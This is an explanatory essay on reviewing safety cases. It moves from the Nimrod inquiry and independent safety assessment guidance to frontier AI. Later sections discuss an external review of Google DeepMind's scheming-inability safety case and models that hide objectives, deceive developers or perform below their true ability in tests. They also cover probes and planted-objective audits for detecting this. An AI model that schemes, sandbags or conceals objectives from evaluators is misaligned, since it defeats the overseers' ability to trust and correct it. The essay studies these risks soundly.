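The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) describes assessment as "forming judgements about the safety of a system" from the information in its safety case. The assessor first decides how rigorous to be by considering how likely the case is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do at worst. The assessor can't rely on the developer's own estimate of the risk for this decision. If the case for the factory press wrongly concludes that the press is almost harmless, an assessor who does a light review for that reason would probably miss the error. The developer's experience is also an ambiguous indicator of how likely errors are, since beginners make mistakes through unfamiliarity and veterans through complacency.

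Rigour depends partly on coverage (how many strands of the argument the assessor examines) and depth (how far the assessor follows each one). An assessor of the press might read the argument for every hazard but stop at the test report summaries, or might follow a single hazard down to the raw logs and the sensors' calibration. The group expects full coverage for complex, new or dangerous systems. For low-risk systems and modest variants of established ones, the assessor can take a sample, at random or concentrated on the hazards with the worst consequences.

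A random sample can easily miss a few bad arguments. Suppose the safety case for the press covers 60 hazards, and the arguments for three of them are badly flawed. An assessor who examines ten hazards at random has a 57% chance of missing all three. To cut that chance below 5%, the assessor would have to examine 38. Concentrating on the hazards with the worst consequences is more efficient, but only if somebody has classified the hazards correctly.

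The assessor also has to choose how to examine each item. The group gives examples of lighter and more rigorous methods, including these:

| What the assessor examines | Less rigorous | More rigorous |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Check that they are credible | Structured reading by several reviewers |
| Calculations | Judge whether the answer is plausible | Repeat them, try a different method, vary the inputs |
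| Tests | Judge whether the results are plausible | Examine the tests' applicability, coverage, method, conduct and results |
| The list of hazards | Informal assessment | Structured analysis of whether it is complete and correct |
| Measures against hazards | Check that selected hazards have plausible ones | Analyse the argument and evidence for every hazard |

With the lighter methods, assessors mostly judge whether something looks plausible, so the result depends heavily on what they already believe. Repeating a calculation takes more work, but the result depends less on the assessor's expectations.

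Assessors gather evidence by auditing whether people followed their plans, reading documents, interviewing staff, watching tests and sometimes doing their own analysis. For a serious hazard, an assessor may insist on watching the test. But even if the press passes, the result is weak evidence unless the assessor has also checked the purpose of the test and whether the test rig resembles the factory.

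The assessor has to adjust the plan to fit the findings. If the tests of the press are weak, more of the argument depends on the fault tree, so the assessor should examine the tree more closely than planned. If the safety case lacks the level of detail the assessor wanted to examine, the group counts that as a weakness in the case, not as a reason to look less closely. Assessors may review drafts, but their opinion applies to the final version, which may arrive when little time is left to change the system. The client can comment on the assessor's report but cannot veto it.

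The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) requires assessors to distinguish fact and evidence from opinion and judgement when they report. It also advises them to avoid subjectivity in their findings, because "such opinions cannot be adequately defended". This advice is compatible with their job of forming judgements if it means that they should give reasons other people can check. A developer can dismiss "I am uneasy about the tests" more easily than "The report does not explain the choice of these 500 sequences, and none of them releases the button twice within ten milliseconds." The assessor still needed judgement to see that the missing sequence mattered. The group also expects assessors to justify their conclusions with argument and evidence, so in effect they write their own short case about the developer's safety case.

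An assessor who finds a gap can point it out but should not design the remedy. The assessor can explain how to interpret a standard, but recommending a particular guard for the press would give the assessor an interest in the guard's success. If the project does not accept the assessor's judgement, the assessor should report the danger to whoever is responsible for the system's safety, including the safety authority if necessary.

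The customer and the assessor agree on the depth of the work. The code warns assessors about pressure over time and money from the client or from their own employer. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* says that safety may suffer if the contract does not allow an adequate assessment.

None of this guidance specifies how much evidence is enough. Assessors should examine the evidence until they are confident enough to state clearly that the system meets, or will meet, its safety requirements, and the group leaves them to judge when they have reached that point.

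### Thomas's four questions

In his 2014 post, Thomas set out four questions that help to show how far the evidence falls short. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. What properties does the system need in order to be dependable enough for its intended use, and how does anyone know that these would be enough?
2. What evidence would be adequate to show that it has them?
3. Is it practical to obtain that evidence? If not, what is the strongest related property for which strong evidence is practical?
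4. What are the people involved going to do about the gap between the answers to questions 1 and 3?

Suppose the factory's owner decides that the press may close unintentionally at most once in 10 million cycles, or about once in five and a half years at 5,000 cycles a day. Adequate evidence might be 30 million failure-free cycles that resemble real use, which would support that limit with 95% confidence. A test rig that completes a cycle every five seconds would take nearly five years to run them. If the owner can wait only three months, the rig will complete about 1.5 million cycles, which can support a limit of one unintentional closure in 500,000 cycles at best. At the factory's pace, that could mean one every 100 days, 20 times as often as the owner's limit allows.

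The questions are useful even when nobody can quantify the answers, because they separate the claim people need from the claim they can support. An author who starts from the available evidence can easily overlook this difference and write a top claim to fit that evidence. The arithmetic also leaves half of the first question unanswered, since the owner still has to explain why one unintended closing in 10 million cycles would be acceptable.

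### Dealing with the gap

According to Thomas, the usual answer to the fourth question is to rely on the developer having followed best practice, as described in a standard. The maker of the press would point out that it had used every method IEC 61508 recommends for the required integrity level. Thomas finds this understandable, because an assessor can check compliance at a reasonable cost and a developer who has used the methods has probably avoided some mistakes. But compliance cannot make up the missing factor of 20, because nobody knows how much the methods reduce the failure rate.

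Bertrand Ricque, a programme manager at the defence company Sagem, replied to Thomas that the reasoning looks circular. Standards such as IEC 61508 themselves specify the properties a system needs and, less strictly, the evidence for them, so appealing to the standard leads back to the first two questions. Ricque added that people often take compliance to mean skipping engineering work that the standard calls for, and that most of the time they have never read the standard.

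Another way, which Thomas recommends, is to declare the gap and ask the customer or regulator to acknowledge that the reasoning is good enough for their purposes. The owner of the press would then sign a statement that the target is one unintended closing in 10 million cycles, that the tests support only one in 500,000, and that good development practice has to cover the difference. This gives the decision to somebody with the authority to make it and leaves an honest record, but it does not make the press safer. The owner may not understand the numbers, and the operators, whose hands are at risk, may never see the statement. The method also depends on the developer being honest about the gap.

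Restricting how people use the system can narrow the gap by reducing what the evidence has to show. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, endorses McDermid and Kelly's point that systems normally enter service with limitations. A safety case should therefore argue that the risks are under control and indicate where they need further work. Suppose the factory fits a guard that keeps hands out of the press in at least 19 of every 20 unintended closings. One unintended closing in 500,000 cycles would then mean at most one injury in 10 million cycles. But that figure requires evidence about the guard, and operators must leave the guard in place even when it slows them down.

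Operators can also relax limits over the years. The Ministry of Defence repeatedly extended the Nimrod's out-of-service date and flew the ageing aircraft more intensively from the late 1990s. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old aircraft tended to describe the aircraft as originally designed and ignore their deterioration.

The customer or regulator can also commission people separate from the supplier to run checks that could in principle disprove the claim that the system is acceptable. Peter Bishop of Adelard, who joined the same discussion, reported that Britain's nuclear regulators require such "independent confidence building measures". For the press, an outside team might draw its own fault tree without seeing the developer's, or search for sequences of button signals that make the press close. If the team tries hard and cannot disprove the claim, an assessor has reason to be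 more confident in it, though somebody has to judge how much more. Of these ways of dealing with the gap, only this one produces new evidence about the press's logic.

Drew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York, proposed reversing Thomas's questions to ask which activities or tests would reveal the problem if the system lacked the properties it needs. He argued that focusing on showing that something is true hinders a proper search for evidence that it is false. Since most evidence cannot fully establish a property, he thought the best option was to choose evidence with a good chance of revealing that the property is missing.

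Rae's question separates activities that otherwise look equally respectable. Three months on the test rig would almost certainly reveal a fault that closes the press once in 100,000 cycles, but would have only about a 14% chance of revealing one that does so once in 10 million. An audit of the development records would show whether the company had skipped required tests, but would probably reveal neither fault. The outside team's fault tree might reveal both, because an analyst can find a mistake in the logic however rarely it causes a failure. The question serves much the same purpose as estimating how often unsafe systems would pass a test, but an assessor can use it without inventing a percentage.

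Rae also asked the other engineers how often they had seen a safety analysis show that a nearly finished design was unsafe and lead to a correction. He had seen many quantitative risk analyses of such designs, and he recalled them leading to corrections only when somebody reviewed the analysis, never when the analysts first carried it out. This is one engineer's recollection, but if it is typical, correcting unsafe designs at this stage depends heavily on reviewers.

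### The Nimrod sign-off

Reviewers failed badly with the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official report on the loss, Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

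According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team did not read the reports carefully and later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

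QinetiQ never clarified its role. The person it sent to the critical handover meeting was inadequately briefed and asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ then signed off the work "without even having read any of the BAE Systems Reports". According to Haddon-Cave, it did so during a PowerPoint session.

Someone without rare expertise could have spotted the problem by checking a few hazards at random. If 40% of the hazards were open, a random sample of five would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one open hazard. The reports were objective evidence, in the auditors' sense, that the work was incomplete, but the independent adviser did not open them. Sampling only hazards with a serious classification might have been less effective, because H73 had no classification at first and was later given the wrong one.

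The review blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A service record can be good evidence, but here it became a reason not to look for other evidence. The record was also weaker than it seemed, because BAE's predecessor did not fit the permanent refuelling equipment until about 1989, and there had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

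Haddon-Cave also listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote very long documents, partly to justify their invoices. Some cases were produced only for compliance and gave the customer the answer it wanted. Audits tended to examine the process rather than the substance of the case. Witnesses had made similar complaints several years earlier to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told it that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom assessed whether the safety case itself was adequate. Kelly had also warned that the skills needed to challenge a safety case are too often missing.

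Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the armed services or their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. These changes should bring more knowledge into the case, but they would not have made QinetiQ read it. The ISA Working Group's code addresses that problem more directly by requiring assessors to be competent, to plan their work and to report when they lack the resources to do it properly. The group checked the code against Haddon-Cave's findings before issuing the 2012 version.

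The Nimrod case shows how badly review can fail, but not how often it does. Investigators seldom study a safety case closely unless there has been an accident, so they rarely examine reviews in which an assessor's awkward question led to a redesign that prevented a fire.

### Whether review makes systems safer

Research has done little to fill this gap. Habli and colleagues describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as weak. A 2017 NASA study, which they consider the main work on the subject, relied on published literature and interviews. They dismiss published accounts of large, successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They do not conclude that safety cases fail to work. Better evidence is hard to gather because companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data, the accidents that matter are extremely rare, and no manager is likely to pay for assuring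 the same system twice for comparison.

Even the rules of thumb for deciding how much assurance a system needs have not yet been tested in this way. One is the McDermid Square, a diagram that appeared in British defence guidance in 2007. Under this rule, a safety case needs more argument, evidence and independence when the problem and its solution are less familiar. Habli and colleagues use it to illustrate how researchers could test such a theory. Their example compares three ways of assuring aircraft software: a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a detailed hazard log, and the usual documents for DO-178C. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood the software's dangers better. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years.

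Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a conventional wheel-braking system, but a real difference for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously. They admit the study would be expensive and consider case studies of real projects more practical. One example they give of a useful finding is that safety cases help only when developers expect a regulator to review them rigorously. If that were true, improving the notation would achieve little without good assessors.

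Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) asked practitioners for their opinions in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* They invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed. Two were assessors at a US federal certifying agency, and the others were developers, safety analysts and researchers. All nine had six to 25 years of experience. After the interviews, they rated the importance of each benefit and challenge from 1 to 5.

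Ratings averaged 3.86 for both better communication and more rigorous thinking about safety, 3.71 for help with new systems that no regulations yet cover, and 3.14 for ease of engaging with the diagrams. One assessor valued safety cases as a way for manufacturers to present their design to someone who knows nothing about it. The most important challenge was navigating very large cases. Participants also worried that the format's flexibility lets manufacturers overlook or omit dangers, which is a serious problem for an assessor who sees only what the manufacturer has included.

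The sample was small and probably favourable to safety cases, since the researchers recruited from their own contacts and from people who attended safety conferences and workshops. The averages are consistent with whole-number ratings from seven people but not from nine, so two participants seem not to have answered those questions. Even a larger survey would have recorded only what people think safety cases are good for. Finding out whether review works would require comparing how many faults assessors find with a safety case and without one.

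### Whether two assessors would agree

No published study appears to have measured whether two competent assessors, examining the same safety case separately, would reach the same verdict. Cheng and colleagues report a high level of agreement, but it was between researchers labelling interview transcripts. Without a study of assessors, nobody can say how much a developer's chance of approval depends on which assessor it gets.

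The nearest measurement comes from computer security. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 controls, differed by one level on 11, and differed by more on the remaining one. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalised larger differences. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

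The assessors disagreed mainly where documents described a control but they had nothing separate to inspect. For example, a project might document that it scans its code for vulnerabilities but have no automatic step that enforces the scan. This gives some support to the demand for objective evidence, because the assessors agreed more easily when they had something to examine. But they were scoring one control at a time by a published rubric. An assessor of a safety case has to decide whether a long argument supports its conclusion, and agreement on that may well be lower.

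Agreement between assessors would not prove their verdict right. The Nimrod project team and its independent adviser both signed off the same flawed safety case. As a better test, researchers could plant a dozen flaws in a safety case, give copies to several assessors and count how many flaws each one found. This would apply Rae's question to the assessors themselves by testing whether they would notice a bad safety case. The experiment would take a lot of expert time, which may be why nobody seems to have done it.

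### Language models as reviewers

Software could take over some of the reading. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention that a safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They had four language models review four published assurance cases, including one for a pump that delivers pain relief and another for part of a driverless car's software. The models applied four criteria from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation:

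- whether a reader can follow how the evidence supports the claims
- whether the case obeys the rules of the notation
- whether it is complete and unambiguous
- whether the argument withstands criticism

The researchers tried three kinds of instruction: a plain request, detailed steps, and detailed steps with a worked example. They ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

Each model also scored the assurance cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The models agreed on individual cases about as often as chance would produce, although the average scores all lay between 2.5 and 3.75. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. This form of the measure somewhat exaggerates the disagreement because it treats scores of 2 and 3 as no closer than scores of 1 and 5. Still, a developer who submitted a case to one of these models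 would have learned little about how the other three would score it.

One of the researchers then rated the reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, again from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). With detailed steps and a worked example, the averages were as follows.

| Model | All ratings | Usefulness when checking the notation | Usefulness when criticising the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
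| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 2.55 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.53 | 3.50 | 3.55 |

The overall averages were much worse with a plain request, between 2.92 and 3.59. Even with the worked example, most of the models were noticeably more useful for checking the notation than for criticising the argument, which is where a human assessor would most want help.

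DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged that the pump's safety case offered no evidence for the claim that the pump prevented overdoses. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged a second claim, about doses that were too small, as also lacking evidence, apparently because the two claims had the same label in the diagram. The models also raised objections about supporting documents that the researchers had not been able to give them, whereas a human assessor would have asked for the documents.

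These ratings are weak evidence of how well the models review. One co-author of the paper rated all 960 reviews, after working out guidelines on a sample with another co-author. They had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so the scores do not measure what proportion of the flaws the models found. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. But all four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and current ones are much more capable.

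Experiments with planted flaws would be far cheaper to run on language models than on human assessors. Researchers could insert hundreds of flaws into safety cases, count how many each model found, and repeat the test for each new model. The results would apply best to flaws visible in the documents. A model that read BAE's reports on the Nimrod would very probably have noticed that 40% of the hazards were open. A model would find it much harder to notice a danger that no document mentioned, such as the wet runway at Warsaw.

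## Whether tests of AI behaviour can support a safety claim

An assessor looking for a danger that no document mentions usually starts from a description of the system. For the factory press, she can read the state machine and look for sequences of button signals that the designers overlooked. A frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) has no equivalent of the state machine.

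A general-purpose AI model has no full specification, because people use it to draft letters, write software and operate other programs, and its developer cannot list the right response to every request. The developer can write general rules, such as refusing to help with serious crimes, but a proof that the model follows them would need an exact definition of the requests each rule covers. Engineers in other industries derive many safety requirements from established regulations and standards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI does not yet have such standards.

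The model also learns its behaviour, whereas engineers wrote the rule that makes the press abort, and an assessor can find and check that rule. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic process adjusts until the model predicts text well and gives answers that people rate highly. An assessor could prove the training program correct and still know very little about how the trained model will answer. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with networks this complex, since engineers have long doubted that such methods are practical even for simpler software.

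Assessors therefore depend heavily on tests, which cover a tiny part of the possible uses. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words. Nearly all are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any set of tests. A random sample of real use would help, but it would become less representative as users found new uses and developers connected models to new tools. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommended that developers start writing safety cases anyway, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

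### From a test score to a claim about use

A behavioural evaluation tests an AI model only by what it does on chosen tasks. Suppose testers give a model 50 tasks that require a dangerous skill, and it completes two. Their log records the model version, the instructions, the tools available to the model, its outputs and the scoring rule. Like the log of the press tests, this log is good objective evidence of what happened, although a second run may give a slightly different score because a model's answers can vary.

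To conclude that the model cannot cause severe harm in use, an assessor also has to believe several things that the log does not establish:

- Causing the harm would require this skill.
- The tasks measure the skill, and the model did not fail them for some other reason, such as clumsiness with the tools.
- Better instructions, better tools or more computing time would not have raised the score much.
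- The model behaves in use as it did in the tests.
- The system in use is the system tested, without extra tools, memory or access.

Success is more informative than failure here, because completing even one task unaided shows that the model has some of the skill. The 48 failures show only that it did not complete those tasks under those conditions, not that it was unable to.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

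In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that the model lacked abilities it would need to cause severe harm while in use inside the company, even if its aims conflicted with its developers' intentions. It argued that severe harm would require both stealth and situational awareness (the model's understanding of its own circumstances), and that tests showed the model was not capable enough in these areas.

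*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped to develop, and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, hoping to counter any confirmation bias in the original case.

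The reviewers praised the safety case for its clear structure, thoughtful tests and openness about its weaknesses, but they had trouble establishing what it claimed. It did not define "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also left unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and human supervisors. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists "What is the system?" and "How good does it have to be?" among its main questions for AI developers. Without answers to these questions, an assessor cannot tell whether the tests resemble the way the system will be used.

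The reviewers also doubted that severe harm would require exceptional ability. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those people to do it. The diagram of the argument cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning.

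The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code. Both were accidents that ordinary controls failed to stop. The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample because it caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

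### Three tests of the evidence

Two of the reviewers weighed DeepMind's test results by asking whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They considered three aspects of the evidence:

- Proxy validity: do the tasks reasonably represent the ability in question?
- Performance: do the results reliably show that the model does poorly on the tasks?
- Transfer: does doing poorly on the tasks show that the model lacks the ability in real use?

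They graded the support for each claim as strong, moderate, weak, mixed or negative.

| Aspect | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate | Weak |
| Performance | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transfer | Weak | Weak |

None of the claims received the top grade for support. The results gave moderate support to the narrow claims that the model did not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the broad claims that it lacked the abilities in any form that would matter in use.

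The main problem with the 11 situational awareness tests was that nine were variations on the same task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model might also fail because it gave up too early or used its tools badly. Most of the tests took place in a single session, whereas a system with a memory could learn about its circumstances over many sessions. Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support for that part of the case, and DeepMind itself had warned that its comparisons with human performance used few people and gave noisy results.

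Barrett and colleagues do not report numerical estimates because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to real use, and a more precise calculation would not have settled either. The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but its outputs "were not directly useful". This is notable because Bloomfield had himself recommended confirmation measures for weighing evidence. Their experience supports using the measures to organise a discussion, but gives little reason to expect that they can be used to calculate confidence in an AI system.

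### The counter-cases and their limits

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case fails. In the first, they argue that the evaluations cannot justify the conclusion because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model performed below its true ability, and had not argued that behavioural tests were a sufficient kind of evidence for such a serious claim. They add that no test of this kind could demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, the aviation target, though nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent for AI models.

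According to the second counter-case, the safety case relied on human oversight without specifying who would review the model's work or who could stop it.

According to the third, evidence about the product is not enough. Developers update models continually, and without controlled records of each change, results for one version may not apply to the next. The reviewers also wanted evidence about the integrity of the testing software, the company's safety governance and the competence of its staff. The National Research Council's committee would have agreed about the records, but the reviewers went further and treated a company's safety culture as part of the case.

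They judged the safety case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, called its approach to misalignment exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used the same word two months later. If the safety case was only research, the complaints about missing hazard logs and risk targets are much weaker, but the finding of weak support still stands because it concerns what the tests show.

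The review also came too late to affect any decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had limited the case to the model and its immediate successors within four months, and the review appeared almost a year after the case. The reviewers suggest studying whether a faster review is possible.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, is relevant to the dispute. It adds a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness, with conditions for accepting the risk from a model that reaches it. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the definition of this level "notably vague" and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

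Under version 3.1, DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This is again a claim that the model lacks an ability, supported mainly by evaluations. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company reviews a safety case before externally launching a model that has reached a relevant critical level. The policy therefore calls for the most explicit argument when a model seems dangerous, while the assessor of a model that seems safe may have only the test results and DeepMind's interpretation of them. The company says this interpretation will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

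### The argument that behavioural tests cannot verify safety

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the problem goes beyond any particular set of tests. Some safety claims are that a model lacks an internal property, such as a hidden objective, but tests record only outputs. A model that has the property but does not show it during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it, so an assessor cannot use the record to tell them apart.

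They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true, but they object that people treat such claims as better supported than they are.

The argument is sound for a model that would never reveal the property in testing, but for other models a clean result carries some weight. Suppose half of all models with a hidden objective would reveal it during a thorough set of tests. A model without a hidden objective would then be about twice as likely to produce a clean result as a model with one, so a clean result would be modest evidence that the model has none. But nobody knows the true proportion, and it may fall as models improve. It is therefore justified to say that tests "cannot verify" that a model has no hidden objective, but too strong to say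 that they provide no evidence.

Researchers can plant hidden objectives in models and ask other people to find them, to investigate what proportion are found. Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind experiment of this kind by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which teams that could examine the model's internal workings did considerably better than a team that could not.

Seth and Sankarapu's claim about what governance demands, in the second half of their title, is harder to support. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary policies, but checked only four against the original text. They give California's SB 53 their worst rating. By their own account, the law explicitly requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks and to disclose critical incidents. Seth and Sankarapu infer that the report is meaningful only if developers can establish the absence of dangerous properties.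 A regulator might answer that the law requires an honest account of the assessment, not proof. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that many of these rules may have been deliberately written to require a responsible process because nobody can fully verify the outcome.

### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which developers supplement behavioural tests with three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

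- A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as deception, from the model's internal activity.
- Activation patching replaces part of that activity with activity from a different input, to find out which parts cause a behaviour.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the relevant structure emerged during that training.

An independent body would set minimum results in advance. The probe would need to score at least 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An outside verifier would then try to reproduce the developer's results within a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single high-end chip, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

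Such scores are achievable in some settings. Seth and Sankarapu report that probes built by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored between 0.96 and 0.999, and caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even probes this accurate might not be enough to show that deception is absent. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that checked a million responses would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest ones, and somebody would have to sort through them all.

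The trial also avoids the hardest claims. It accepts only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as that a model refuses certain dangerous requests, which a verifier can decide on a set of test cases. "The model has no hidden objective" would not qualify until somebody restated it so that test cases could decide it, yet this is the type of claim for which Seth and Sankarapu find behavioural evidence inadequate. A successful trial would show that verifiers can reproduce evidence from inside a model, but would not by itself show that such evidence can establish the absence of something like a hidden objective.

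They recognise that a probe can work reliably for the wrong reasons and that their proposal might replace one kind of fragile assurance with another, so they ask for three kinds of evidence. If the trial fails, they want governments to narrow the claims that developers have to substantiate. They would also substantially revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone, or if the internal evidence identified misaligned models no better than well-designed behavioural tests did.

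### Claims that evaluations can support

Behavioural tests can give much stronger support to a limited claim. Suppose the factory installs a chatbot that answers operators' questions about the press, and the claim is that it almost never recommends removing the guard. Testers draw 3,000 questions and answers at random from ordinary working days, and press specialists find no such recommendation. The testers can then be 95% confident that the chatbot gives this advice in fewer than one answer in 1,000, as long as neither the chatbot nor the questions change. At 200 questions a day, that could still mean one dangerous answer every five days, so the factory might add a filter or bolt the guard in place.

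Here the claim is about the chatbot's answers, which are what the tests record. Specialists can recognise a bad answer, and because the sample comes from real use, the assessor does not have to assume that the chatbot behaves the same way outside a test.

Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural evidence is often adequate for claims about matters such as demographic bias, resistance to specified kinds of faulty input, and narrow limits on what a system can do. They give their best rating to AI Verify, a Singaporean testing toolkit, because others can check most of its claims by repeating the tests. They also accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability.

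It is harder to say whether tests can support Google DeepMind's claim that a model lacks a capability. The best argument for relying on tests is that they can leave a margin. A model that fails even easy tasks after a serious effort to help it succeed probably cannot do the hard ones, just as someone who tries hard and cannot lift 20 kilograms does not need to be tested with 200. DeepMind uses a similar idea when it sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It also tries to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power, so that a low score reflects a lack of ability rather than a poor test.

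This argument still works only if the easy tasks involve the same skill as the hard ones. The reviewers found only weak support for this in DeepMind's safety case. The margin also shrinks as developers improve their models, and customers want some of the abilities in question, such as planning.

Defenders of evaluations can also point out that regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept estimates of risk without demanding certainty. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers in those fields understand comparatively well how their products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the products operate. Their reply is persuasive for a general-purpose model that anyone can use for anything, but less so for the factory's chatbot, because the factory can restrict who uses it, for what, and with which tools. Developers who want to rely on behavioural tests therefore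 have a reason to make a separate, narrower case for each use. The general-purpose model would still need its own safety case, and the factory's evidence would not support it.

### A safety case that begins before training

Feakins and colleagues, who work at the University of York, would reduce the weight that tests of the finished model have to carry. Most published proposals for frontier AI safety cases ask whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Established industries develop the case from the start of design until the system's retirement. An aircraft is safe to fly, they argue, because its engineers took decisions throughout development to reduce the danger, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They would make several changes:

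- Developers would start the case before training and use it to justify early choices, such as what to leave out of the training data.
- They would keep a hazard log, as engineers do elsewhere, and update it after release.
- For each hazard, they would first try to eliminate it, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally record the remaining risk. A named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept that risk.
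- They would derive specific safety requirements from industry standards, once suitable standards exist.
- They would write an argument linking each claim to its evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for attaching evidence directly to a claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

Barrett and colleagues found the same step missing from DeepMind's case, and they too want hazard logs and an explicit statement of the remaining risk. They add that a developer should state in advance which changes would invalidate the case, such as a new version of the model or a wider deployment.

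To illustrate their approach, Feakins and colleagues drew a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers two hazards: a model that deceives its developers about its aims, and a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, it considers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on various models and methods, so the example shows how to organise a case but does not show that anyone could complete one for a real model.

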